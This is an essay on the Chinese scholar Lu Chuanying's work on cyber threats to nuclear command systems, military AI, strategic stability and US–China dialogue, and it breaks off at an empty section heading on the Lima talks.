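# Lu Chuanying on military AI, strategic stability and US–China dialogue on AI risk

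## Who Lu Chuanying is and what strategic stability means

Lu Chuanying (鲁传颖) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who works on cybersecurity, the governance of cyberspace and artificial intelligence. He is a professor and vice dean at the School of Political Science and International Relations of Tongji University in Shanghai. Before that he worked for years at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a think tank. Much of his work with American specialists concerns the danger that a hacked or badly automated military computer could help push China and the United States into a war neither government wants, possibly a nuclear one.

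Nuclear strategists discuss such dangers in terms of strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. The idea is much older than today's AI, but the military technology has changed. Lu is a non-resident fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and was a guest on its podcast episode *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). The episode notes list intelligence analysis, early warning, command links, autonomous combat platforms and decision-making as areas of military work that AI is entering.

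### From computer science to cyber diplomacy

Lu has a first degree in computer science and a master's and doctorate in international politics, according to his SIIS staff profile, *Lu Chuanying*. He also studied at the Johns Hopkins–Nanjing University centre and held visiting fellowships at Oxford and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. His technical training shows in his writing, where he gives more space than most political scientists do to how software fails.

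At SIIS he became deputy director of the Institute for Public Policy and Innovation and secretary-general of a research centre on the international governance of cyberspace. SIIS set up the centre in December 2018 with partners including Fudan, Nanjing and Xiamen universities and, more unusually for an academic centre, the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *关于中美建立网络-核指挥、控制与通信系统稳定性的报告* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) lists the partners. Lu co-authored this study of cyber threats to nuclear command, which SIIS wrote jointly with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

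For most of this time he studied cyberspace. China-US Focus' *Lu Chuanying*, his author page at an online magazine, collects eight commentaries from January 2015 to July 2022, nearly all about cybersecurity. In one from December 2015, he proposed that China and the United States each promise not to attack financial institutions and that they share information on threats from third parties. The selected publications in CASSIS's *Dr. Chuanying Lu*, his May 2023 profile as a visiting fellow at the University of Bonn, cover cyber stability, the public naming of hackers and the decoupling of the two countries' technology sectors, and none has AI in its title.

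He had nonetheless written on AI by then. In a 2018 article with John Mallery, a computer scientist at MIT, he treated AI governance as a "regime complex", a political science term for a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. This would have been familiar to anyone from cyber governance, since the United Nations for a time had two separate bodies negotiating over state behaviour online. AI became central to his work in October 2023. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Constructing international rules for the development of AI"), surveyed the areas that such rules cover and the ways China might help write them. Lu was the first of seven authors and by then was also affiliated with CISS.

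Lu appears to have moved to Tongji in 2025, judging by his listed affiliations. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, still listed him at SIIS for its webinar on 10 January 2025, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Issue 13 of the Chinese journal *Frontiers* that year listed him as a Tongji professor. Such listings lag behind events, and CISS's *LU Chuanying* gives Tongji in the heading but SIIS in the biography. He was vice dean by May 2026, his title at the Shanghai Forum for Lu (2026), *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks.) He is also vice president of the Shanghai Association for Artificial Intelligence and Social Development.

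### How much weight his views carry

Lu has worked close to government. In the 2021 study, the SIIS centre describes itself as serving China's highest decision-making bodies in cyber and foreign affairs. SIIS's more recent *Center for International Cyberspace Governance* gives a more modest description, mentioning intellectual support for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator and the Foreign Ministry have both sponsored research projects that Lu contributed to. His new school houses the *Tongji Base for Research on International Governance of Cyberspace* (2021), one of ten such bases in the country under the regulator and the Ministry of Education.

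Access does not prove influence, though, and a think tank's account of whom it serves is partly advertising. Lu disclaims any official role. Before giving an opinion on AGI at the Brookings webinar, he said he was "not representing the Chinese" and was offering a personal understanding. His colleague Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, then described a fierce debate inside China on the same question, with Lu on the sceptical side. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American participant, doubted that anyone on the panel could speak for either country's military. She added that Washington had published policies on military AI, while the American side was still waiting for comparable Chinese statements.

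So Lu's views are good evidence of what a well-connected Chinese specialist thinks is prudent, but not of what the PLA does. His Chinese-language writing also calls for some caution. When he discusses the militarisation of cyberspace in his 2025 *Frontiers* essay, he lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France as powers that have built up their cyber forces. He leaves China off that list and mentions it later as the source of a solution.

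### Strategic stability, narrow and broad

Chinese specialists disagree about what strategic stability covers. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Li Bin, a Tsinghua arms-control scholar and one of Lu's co-authors on the 2021 study, describes two schools. The holistic school defines it as the overall stability of relations between nations, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li's example is Men Honghua of Tongji, who heads the cyberspace base there. Li belongs to the reductionist school, which defines it as low incentives to launch a nuclear attack and low incentives to race for arms. He does not place Lu in either school. The reductionist definition is more useful for judging military AI, because an analyst can check whether a system affects either incentive.

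Strategic stability has two parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability holds when neither side believes that firing first in a confrontation would leave it better off than waiting. Arms-race stability holds when neither side believes that it must build more weapons to stay safe. Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A state that doubts it has this ability has reason to strike first in a crisis and to keep building weapons in peacetime.

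Missile defences that make little difference to a large arsenal can stop most of the warheads a small one has left after a surprise attack, so doubt comes more easily to the smaller power. To take hypothetical numbers, suppose a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of a state's 200 warheads, leaving ten. If the attacker's missile defences can stop eight, two get through. A state with 2,000 warheads that suffered the same proportional loss would have 100 left, and 92 would get through the same defences.

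Li's history of the Chinese arsenal follows this logic. China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s and for a long time kept very few. It refused to disclose the number so that no attacker could be confident of destroying them all. As American detection improved, this secrecy was no longer enough, and China turned to mobile launchers and submarines. The United States worked on finding them and on intercepting whatever survived, an effort strategists call damage limitation. Missile defence alarms Chinese experts most, and the recent American plan for the Golden Dome system has revived their complaint that Washington is abandoning strategic stability.

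American strategists object that if Washington accepted mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can always retaliate against the other, Beijing might feel freer to use conventional force against its neighbours. Levite and colleagues report that this, rather than a Chinese nuclear first strike, is the main American fear, and that US policy towards China has never rested on mutual vulnerability in the way its policy towards Russia has. They try to address both worries by defining strategic stability as a situation in which neither side would start a military conflict with the other or with America's allies, and neither would think a first strike on the other's strategic forces feasible even if fighting broke out. The first part of this definition goes beyond Li's version and looks like a concession to the American concern.

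Politicians have since given the phrase a looser meaning. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, a People's Daily commentary from June 2026, says the two countries have agreed on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". That sounds more like Men's usage than Li's, and a reader should not take it as an agreement about nuclear forces.

Arms races arise from what theorists call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. In the 2025 *Frontiers* essay *Security Dilemmas, Evolutionary Order of Cyberspace, and the Chinese Solution*, Lu accepts this standard account and adds a second cause, defects in the technology. Large programs contain errors that nobody can completely remove, and programmers who inherit old code may not fully understand it, so a state cannot measure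 how exposed it is. Verification is also harder. Technical means can establish what kind of weapon a rival has and when and where it was launched, but the effects of a cyberattack often become clear only afterwards, and the attacker can deny everything.

Lu's example is an American operation during the 2018 midterm elections that forced the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation suspected of election interference, offline for a day. The United States meant it as a warning, but Lu argues that Russia might have read it as an act of war and hit back harder. The example is weaker than it first appears, because he describes what Russia could have concluded and offers no sign that it did. Still, this kind of escalation is plausible, and it matters much more when the targeted computers belong to a nuclear force.

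### A false warning in a crisis

Two hypothetical nuclear states, A and B, are in a standoff over an island. A has deployed an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It wrongly identifies one of B's patrol boats as a threat and sinks it. An hour later, B's early-warning computers falsely show incoming missiles.

Those computers are part of B's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, sensors, links and computers through which leaders receive warning of attack and order or withhold nuclear use. Levite and colleagues also count supporting systems such as the electricity supply, because NC3 cannot work without them and hackers may be able to reach them. Suppose B's technicians find foreign code in a satellite ground station. A may have planted it only to listen for early notice of an attack by B, or it may mean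 to blind B before striking. The code looks much the same either way, and Levite and colleagues expect officials in that position to assume the worst.

What happens next depends largely on second-strike capability. If B's leaders trust that enough of their missiles would survive an attack to retaliate, they can wait and see whether anything lands. Otherwise, they may fire because they fear losing their missiles while they wait. A war that began this way would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows worse through error, accident or misreading although neither side intended it. B may well have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's action before it takes effect. That person is a safeguard only if they have some time to think and some independent reason to doubt what the screen shows.

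### Confidence-building and the two tracks

A confidence-building measure, such as a notification, a hotline or a shared glossary, can supply such a reason. It stops short of arms control but lowers the risk of misreading. Over a hotline, A could tell B that the sinking was a malfunction and that it has launched nothing. B might not believe it, but would at least have something to weigh against the false alarm. Glossaries take longer. At the Brookings webinar, Xiao Qian recalled that the five recognised nuclear powers needed ten years of difficult discussion to produce the joint glossary of nuclear terms they published in 2022.

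The two governments have tended to disagree about where to begin. Levite and colleagues found that Chinese officials want to build trust before addressing specific problems, while American officials expect specific actions, including restraint, to create trust. Lu leaned towards the Chinese view in a July 2021 commentary, calling trust the basis of any cooperative relationship and saying concrete initiatives are very hard to carry out without it. This fits awkwardly with his advocacy of confidence-building measures, which are usually promoted as steps rivals can take while they still distrust each other.

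Track I refers to official talks between governments, and Track II to unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers. Lu's best-documented role is in Track II, including the dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and CISS have run since 2019. People on Track II can raise subjects that their governments are not ready to discuss, but they need those governments' tolerance. In a piece published by Brookings, Li Bin lists occasions when, in his view, Washington withdrew that tolerance. Exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories, which began in the mid-1990s, stopped after a congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. After 2001, the George W. Bush administration asked that a long-running arms-control conference in Monterey, California, drop strategic stability from its agenda. Li's last example is from September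 2018, when the United States imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the PLA's Equipment Development Department and its leaders over arms purchases from Russia. Li writes that the department and its subordinate units were an important source of the people and knowledge that talks on strategic stability need. His account is from the Chinese side, and he acknowledges that American organisers complain that their Chinese counterparts are not proactive enough.

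## 2017–2021: cyber attacks on nuclear command systems

Before starting Lu's main unofficial project on nuclear risk, the organisers checked that Beijing and Washington would welcome the research, though neither promised to endorse the results. The work ended in April 2021 with a joint study in English and Chinese, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*. In it, Levite, Lyu and colleagues warned that hacking into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems could turn a crisis into a nuclear war that neither government wanted. The study focused on cyber operations and mentioned AI only in passing.

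### Who took part and how they worked

The study has seven authors. George Perkovich, Ariel Levite and Lyu Jinghua worked at Carnegie. The Chinese team was Lu, his SIIS colleague Xu Manshu, Li Bin, and Yang Fan of Xiamen University's law school. The seven consulted sixteen outside experts, including Robert Schmidle, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of US Cyber Command; Lu Yin, who taught at the PLA's National Defence University; and two from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads.

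The teams first met in Washington in March 2017. They held four working meetings and two larger seminars, followed by more than ten online sessions. In 2020, Lu also published an article on the wider subject, "Forging Stability in Cyberspace", in the journal *Survival*.

Because NC3 details are secret, the group used only public information. It discussed how a crisis might go wrong and which remedies each side could accept. Its conclusions therefore come from discussion among well-informed people and were not technically tested. The group acknowledges that it does not know how well either country could attack the other's NC3, and it reports no confirmed case of either having done so. It often distinguishes the views of Chinese and American participants but rarely names individuals, so readers cannot attribute particular sentences to Lu.

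The Chinese text is a close translation of the English, with a few differences. The English text says China "may already be using" one command system for both its conventional and its nuclear missiles. In the Chinese text, Levite and colleagues present this as an American conjecture. The Chinese team seems to have been less willing to make its own claim about how the PLA organises its forces. The Chinese text is also out of date on New START, the US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons. It still discusses what might follow if the treaty lapsed in February 2021, while the English text records that the two countries extended it for five years.

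### From intrusion to nuclear use

A state has good reasons to break into a rival's NC3. It may learn that the rival is preparing to launch, or get some reassurance that it is not. It may let the rival discover the intrusion, hoping that a government unsure of its weapons will behave more cautiously. In a war, it could try to stop the weapons from working. Because of these temptations, Levite and colleagues do not expect governments to give up such operations easily.

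State B's technicians could not tell spying from sabotage because both require someone to enter the network and map it. "When you are in, you are in", a veteran cyber operator says in the study. Defenders who find an intruder need to know who sent it, who authorised the intrusion and whether something worse will follow. Even long investigations rarely answer all of these questions, and in a crisis there may be no time to investigate.

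Many military systems also serve both conventional and nuclear forces, including satellites that can carry messages and give warning for both. The Pentagon is developing Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network meant to link sensors and forces across all the services, and American officials have said it will be "intertwined" with NC3. China's Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, and its long-range radars may serve both. If American hackers disabled one of those radars during a fight over an island, only to protect their own aircraft, Chinese commanders would see a gap in their warning of a nuclear attack. The hackers might not know that the radar had a nuclear role, because secrecy keeps cyber operators and nuclear staff apart even within one government.

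By this stage China's leaders would have to ask whether they could still retaliate. An intruder might have blocked the orders that launch crews need, altered the data on the warning screens or copied secret plans. The leaders would not need proof of any of this to be frightened. Even if their technicians found and repaired one weakness, the leaders would still worry about others that had not been found.

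They might then launch early, fearing that they would soon be unable to launch at all. They might instead adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land, or authorize local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both policies protect a state against losing contact with its forces, but both make a false alarm far more dangerous. If communications then fail, headquarters may be unable to revoke the authority it gave local commanders. The rival, seeing these preparations, may conclude that an attack is coming and raise its own alert.

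A third country could also set this off by impersonating one of the two. Levite and colleagues describe how Russian hackers took over the tools of an Iranian group and used them against organisations in at least 35 countries. The attackers who struck the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false evidence pointing to North Korea. Neither incident involved nuclear weapons, but both show that this kind of deception is practical.

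Each of these steps is plausible, but the authors give no probabilities, and many things have to go wrong in sequence. They also accept that cyber operations are usually less provocative than physical attacks, partly because the public may never hear of them. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests a sensible approach, which is to ask how cyber operations escalate under particular political conditions rather than whether they escalate in general. Foreign code found in a radar station would probably lead to a diplomatic protest in a quiet year, but during a war over Taiwan it could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

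### Why unequal arsenals matter

When the study appeared, the South China Morning Post, citing a 2020 Pentagon report, gave totals of about 5,800 American warheads and about 200 Chinese ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 5,177 American and 600 Chinese warheads for January 2025. Both American totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The ratio of American to Chinese warheads fell from about 29 to one to less than nine to one.

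Chinese experts fear a combined attack in which American weapons destroy most of China's nuclear force, hackers delay the rest and missile defences intercept any missiles that are launched. The fear has some basis. Levite and colleagues judge that, in a war over an American ally, Washington would if necessary probably begin with cyber and conventional attacks on China's retaliatory forces. The United States has also used "left of launch" cyber operations against North Korea, intended to defeat missiles before they take off. Chinese experts believe their country is weaker than the United States in cyberspace, and worry that it might not detect such an intrusion in time.

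An example with invented numbers shows how communications affect a state's ability to retaliate. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 80 per cent of them, leaving 40. If its communications work, its leaders can launch all 40. Missile defences stop eight, so 32 arrive. If hackers have also cut off three-quarters of the surviving forces, leaders can launch only ten warheads, and two arrive after the same defences stop eight.

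With 600 warheads and the same assumptions, 112 would arrive if communications worked and 22 if they did not. A bigger arsenal helps, but if the hackers cut every link, no warhead receives an order, whatever the arsenal's size. Levite and colleagues therefore doubt that more weapons would do much to protect China against cyber attack, since new forces also bring new networks and suppliers for hackers to exploit. The illustration leaves out repair. A broken link may work again within hours and allow late retaliation, so an attacker could not count on escaping it, although leaders under attack could not be sure of the repair.

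This does not explain China's whole build-up. Tong Zhao, who was consulted for the joint study, argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that American military improvements were too gradual to account for a sudden expansion that included three large missile-silo fields. He puts more weight on Xi Jinping's belief that a larger arsenal would change how Washington treats China.

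China's relative weakness may also make its hackers less careful. According to Levite and colleagues, Chinese hackers assume Americans understand that China's arsenal is too small to disarm the United States, so the hackers may underestimate how much their spying inside American NC3 would alarm Washington.

### What each country could do alone

Much of the practical advice is about how a government should control its own hackers. Levite and colleagues want political leaders to consider how a foreign government would react if it discovered an operation. They want technical reviewers to ask whether the code might spread, or whether someone could turn it against its makers. They also call for a clear chain of command, a legal review and an estimate of how much intelligence the government would lose if the operation were discovered. A government could do all this in secret. In Defense One's *How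 Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, Perkovich and Levite add that independent "red teams" should assess sensitive operations, because the people proposing them should not review their own work.

Each country can also make its NC3 harder to disrupt by isolating nuclear networks, securing its suppliers, and building backup command posts and power supplies. One Chinese participant supported such defences but objected to resilience measures meant to offset the other side's nuclear capability. These are hard to tell apart in practice, because a command network that survives a cyber attack is useful both for retaliating and for continuing to fight after a first strike.

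The authors are less consistent about launch policy. They argue that loosening restraints on nuclear use would increase the risk of a mistake, and they list giving local commanders advance authority to launch among the risky reactions to cyber threats. Yet they later mention the same measure as a possible hedge against losing communications, and leave discussion of its merits to other literature.

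Internal controls are also limited because a rival cannot see them and so is not reassured. American experts who had worked in Washington's system for vetting cyber operations saw no sign of a similar process in China, though Beijing may have a secret one.

### A ban, and how anyone would check it

The study's most ambitious joint measure is a promise not to hack into the core of the other side's NC3. The two governments could agree on a general description of what is off limits, or each could give the other a list of protected systems. They could also keep their lists secret and complain when they caught an intruder, who would then have to withdraw or give a convincing explanation. A dishonest rival could use a list to choose targets. A complaint reveals less, but the intruder still learns that it has found something important.

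Chinese participants generally welcomed the idea, but American experts thought it unwise or impractical. They assumed that China would start any war, did not want to give up a means of limiting Chinese missile attacks, and doubted that China would keep the promise. Americans liked another proposal, that each government restrain hackers who act under its direction or from its territory, but Chinese experts doubted that it was feasible in the political climate of the time.

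Lu went further in public, telling the South China Morning Post that the best solution would be a legal agreement prohibiting cyber attacks on each other's nuclear systems. But he thought the lack of trust made such a deal very hard to reach, and that it would be hard to verify because tracing an intruder was "very hard or nearly impossible". He also saw little demand for any joint mechanism. He said a country may publish the technical cause of an air crash so that others can take precautions, but nuclear establishments share almost nothing, so they can overlook their own weaknesses and feel safe.

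Lu overstated the difficulty of attributing cyber attacks. Investigators eventually traced both disguised operations described in his own study to Russians. Lu (2022) acknowledged in *Rules of virtual engagement* that by September 2022 Chinese agencies and companies were publicly attributing attacks to the United States, a change from China's earlier position. Attribution is often possible given time, but an answer that comes months later is of little use in a nuclear crisis.

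Verification is the more serious obstacle. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot detect foreign code in a military network, and neither country would let the other's inspectors search its NC3. A government that finds no intruder cannot tell whether its rival has kept the promise or hidden the intrusion. If Chinese experts are right that their country is behind in detection, China would be especially exposed to cheating. They may still favour a ban because China would give up little by accepting one, as they doubted that it could mount an equally effective attack on American NC3.

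The PLA might not share their enthusiasm. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* describes a range of views within the Chinese military, including both support for cooperation and suspicion that Western cyber rules are meant to preserve American superiority. That suspicion makes the PLA less willing to limit its own operations.

A ban could do some good even without verification. It would give officials in each country grounds to refuse a reckless operation, and might make leaders slower to blame each other for a third party's attack. But a more modest proposal in the study would achieve much of this. Each government would declare that only the authority able to order nuclear use may approve an attack on NC3, including a cyber attack. That promise would be no easier to verify, but the two militaries seem more likely to accept it because neither side would have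 to reveal its networks or give up an option entirely.

### Does Beijing resist confidence-building?

American participants complained that China would not discuss its offensive cyber capabilities or explain its rules for using them, and some took this as a sign of bad faith. Chinese participants replied that asking for such information is just another form of spying when there is no trust. Americans also objected to China's secrecy about its nuclear arsenal. Some participants thought this secrecy dangerous because an opponent who knows little may overreact in a conflict.

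Chinese experts blamed Washington for the lack of trust. A working group on cybersecurity set up in 2013 collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers. The experts asked how Washington could prosecute Chinese officers while seeking a comprehensive dialogue.

Later events mostly support the American complaint about transparency. Zhao recounts that when foreign researchers found the new silo fields, Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills and the government declined to comment. Officials later denied any significant expansion. In November 2021 Xi and President Joe Biden discussed nuclear issues, and the White House reported an agreement to begin moving towards talks on strategic stability. According to Zhao, official dialogue had made little apparent progress by July 2024, and Chinese officials were insisting that the political relationship improve first.

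But the charge is too broad if it covers every confidence-building measure, because it was the Americans who objected to the promise not to hack NC3. Each side tended to prefer the measures that would disadvantage it least. China, with fewer weapons and less confidence in its cyber forces, wanted restraint without disclosure, while the United States wanted disclosure and was reluctant to restrain itself. All the participants agreed that official talks on cyber risks to NC3 should begin quickly, though the Chinese worried that the stronger country would gain more from them. The governments could have started with existing channels, such as the defence hotline and the contacts between their computer emergency teams.

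### What the study says about AI

Levite and colleagues expect AI to make several of these problems worse. NC3 already mixes old and new components that few people fully understand, and adding AI could make it harder for even its operators to understand. They also think AI in NC3 will make false warnings and misdiagnosed faults more likely. A government that has lost confidence in its command system might turn to AI for analysis and decisions, which would add another source of error. For comparison, they cite Dead Hand, a system Moscow developed during the Cold War to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances.

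These warnings are brief and include no detailed AI scenario or test evidence. The authors call for great care in adding AI to warning and command systems, but do not propose requiring human approval for every nuclear launch, the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024. A hacker who falsified radar data could mislead both the AI and the officer asked to approve a launch.

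## 2023–2024: military AI, autonomous weapons and the first official talks

AI was a side issue in the 2021 study of nuclear command. Lu later devoted an essay to it, *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理* ("Artificial intelligence: the application and governance of a strategic technology"), which discusses weapons as part of a larger argument for keeping China among the leading countries in AI. CISS's online copy gives no journal name or date. Lu probably finished the essay between September 2023, the date of a Morgan Stanley report he cites, and February 2024, when the file name suggests CISS posted it.

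### What makes AI strategic

Lu starts from the claim by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, that only nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and AI are truly strategic technologies. In Lu's reading, nuclear weapons qualify because they are so destructive, and cybersecurity because it concerns every information system and the threat of attack never ends. He sees AI as combining both traits, since it could do enormous damage and its security problems are widespread and persistent.

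He then says that a strategic technology must affect society as a whole, be of major importance, and help decide who wins. He argues that AI affects society as a whole because it is a general-purpose technology like the steam engine, with uses in finance, medicine, manufacturing and government. He considers it important because it changes national security and international peace, and he discusses war in this context. On who wins, he points to what economists and sociologists call the Matthew effect, in which an early lead keeps growing. Modern AI needs huge models, a lot of computing power and a lot of data, so the leader captures the market and can spend more on staying ahead. Lu thinks the United States has an absolute lead in algorithms, computing power and data.

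The argument about winning is the weakest of the three. Lu himself writes that practical use of AI is still at an early stage, and he leaves open whether progress will stall after the breakthroughs in generative AI. If it does, latecomers will have time to catch up, and an early lead will matter much less.

### Battlefield decisions and autonomous weapons

Lu says armed forces are already trying out systems such as decision aids, automated logistics, drone swarms and uncrewed ships. He expects these systems to move warfare from what the Chinese military calls "informationised" operations, which depend on networks, to "intelligentised" ones, which depend on AI. He adds that some weapons can now make decisions for themselves, and that the major powers are developing lethal autonomous weapons and testing them in battle.

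He objects to such weapons on humanitarian grounds because they could kill soldiers in very large numbers and could fail to tell civilians from military targets. As evidence of the second danger, he writes that American drones capable of autonomous judgement once mistook innocent civilians for terrorists and killed them. He gives no date, place or source.

The claim does not match the best-known American error of this kind, an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State bomber. People watched his car for hours, chose it as the target and ordered the strike. Air Force investigators blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Drones can do much of their own flying without choosing whom to attack, and Lu may have confused the two. Nobody can check his example without details, so it should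 not count as a documented case of an autonomous weapon killing civilians.

The underlying worry is still reasonable, because software can misidentify people, and nobody has a chance to catch the mistake if a weapon fires without approval. But Lu does not define an autonomous weapon, call for a ban or say how much control a person should keep. His CISS colleagues Xiao and Zhu (2024) were more specific about the definition, suggesting in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that weapons be classified by their level of autonomy.

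Many military uses of AI are not autonomous. Lu wrote about these with Zhang Luyao, a doctoral student at Fudan University, in the *Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making* (2024). One of their examples is a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to give commanders real-time estimates of an enemy's location and intentions during urban fighting. Another is Gospel, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help select targets. A person using such software may still give every order, so their ability to judge its advice is as important as whether the weapon is autonomous.

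However, their treatment of Gospel is careless. They write as if Israel's use of it accounted for more than 30,000 Palestinian casualties, without separating the attacks that involved the system from the rest of the campaign. They also suggest that Israel used AI without restraint partly because no technology companies were involved to prompt moral reflection. Yet they report in the same article that Google and Amazon had a $1.2 billion agreement to provide cloud services to the Israeli military.

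### How civilian and military investment feed each other

In his essay, Lu describes a loop in which commercial competition improves AI, better AI improves what armies can do, and military demand encourages companies to invest more. Zhang and Lu explain how this works. A company that has developed image recognition software for civilian customers can adapt it for military reconnaissance. The military wants tougher and more reliable equipment, so the company improves its product and can sell the better version to civilians. A defence contract also helps the company's reputation. Zhang and Lu cite a market forecast that spending on military AI would grow from $4.53 billion in 2023 to $6.38 billion in 2024, and report that newer commercial firms developed more than half of America's new military AI applications.

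The loop depends on companies being willing to take part. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse intelligence, after its employees objected in 2018. By December 2022 it was sharing a $9 billion military cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its terms. Zhang and Lu see these events as a general change of attitude in Silicon Valley, and the contracts support their view.

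They also see companies' involvement in war as a danger to strategic stability. Companies have their own values and commercial interests, and international rules barely cover what they may do in a war. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplied Ukraine with software for tracking the battlefield, and its chief executive went to Kyiv to make a deal with the government. Such decisions may complicate a government's strategy and make relations between rivals less predictable. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, for example, one side might interpret a company's help to its opponent as an act of the company's home government.

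Zhang and Lu compare the United States, Russia, Israel and France, but not China. They conclude that countries whose companies work closely with the military do better. Their advice is as much about building military AI as controlling it, since they recommend that governments use those companies to make up for weaknesses in the traditional arms industry.

### Four predicaments and one tension

In his essay, Lu groups the dangers of AI into four predicaments. The predicament of survival is that people might lose control of machines that surpass them in understanding and can make their own decisions. He attributes some of this fear to science fiction and to how hard the technology is to understand, though he accepts that AI's opaque reasoning and tendency to fabricate facts add to it. The predicament of security covers the ethics of machines that kill and the security dilemma, which arises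 because states compete for power and technology is a source of power.

The predicament of development he describes is about who benefits from AI. Large platforms already have the data and computing power, while other firms may close and workers may lose their jobs. He cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI could affect about 44 per cent of the labour force within a few years. He lists fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks as governance problems, along with legal questions such as who is responsible when a driverless car crashes.

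Lu thinks all four are too static, because they leave out how quickly governments and companies are building ways to manage AI. He therefore opposes halting AI development. He wants more research into how AI systems reach their answers, technical standards, monitoring, and international rules to restrain states' use of AI in military affairs, diplomacy and trade. He also wants China to advance AI with state support, and cites two meetings of the Communist Party's Politburo in 2023. The April meeting called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence, and the July meeting called for developing AI safely.

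These aims are compatible in principle, because a country can build powerful AI and still promise never to connect it to certain weapons. Lu also expects AI development to keep accelerating whatever anyone does, so he does not see a pause as a real alternative.

But the loop Lu describes makes the combination harder than he admits. If civilian progress strengthens the military, every Chinese advance gives Washington some reason to fear for its lead, and restricting the sale of advanced chips is a fairly predictable response. Lu is therefore recommending that China do the sort of thing that causes the security dilemma he warns about. He condemns the chip restrictions as hegemonic and does not consider that his argument helps to explain them.

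Rules could ease this problem if they limited what armies do with AI rather than how capable it becomes. But Lu names no military use that China should give up, and no way to check whether others had given it up. He also calls safety and governance the key to winning and expects the great powers to fight over who writes the rules, so for him governance is partly another form of competition.

He was still vague on this at the Brookings webinar in January 2025. He said that governments naturally take an interest in military AI but that it was "still not clear" whether this amounted to an arms race. He added that China was very concerned about an arms race and was restraining itself, but he gave no example of that restraint.

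### Woodside and the expectations for talks

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to let officials discuss AI. The White House's later account, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024), described the outcome as a shared view that government experts should meet to address the risks of advanced AI. Chinese commentators described it as the creation of an intergovernmental dialogue. Neither version included a limit on any weapon.

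In a January 2024 article, translated by CSIS as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng predicted more agreement on non-military risks than on military ones. They suggested that the two countries could draft common principles, compare ways of identifying AI-generated video and text, and work together against crime and terrorism. They hoped for little more on military AI than voluntary openness about each country's position and some communication on preventing crises and arms races. They thought the major AI powers were unlikely to agree on arms control soon.

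Part of their evidence was the Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, a non-binding set of principles that the United States published in The Hague in February 2023. By 21 November, 46 countries, not including China, supported a revised version, which had dropped a commitment to keep people in charge of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Wang and Zhu wrote that the commitment was dropped because nuclear forces are sensitive, AI can be used almost anywhere in a military system, and inspection would be very difficult. They added that states with nuclear weapons and states without them would find it even harder to agree on such a norm. They cited no American official for this explanation, though inspectors would face much the same obstacle as with a ban on hacking NC3, and a state could change its software after they left.

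### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The officials met in Geneva six months after Woodside. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they expected no concrete agreement, according to the Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records no decisions and no joint statement.

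Both governments called the discussion constructive but stressed different things. Watson reported that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in global governance.

It is unclear how much the officials discussed weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the meeting focused on military applications and that the two delegations were badly matched. But neither government mentioned military applications in its published account or listed its defence ministry among the participants. Officials may have discussed them privately, but without defence officials they could hardly have settled how either military would use AI.

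The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it did not take place before Biden left office.

### Lima and the decision to use nuclear weapons

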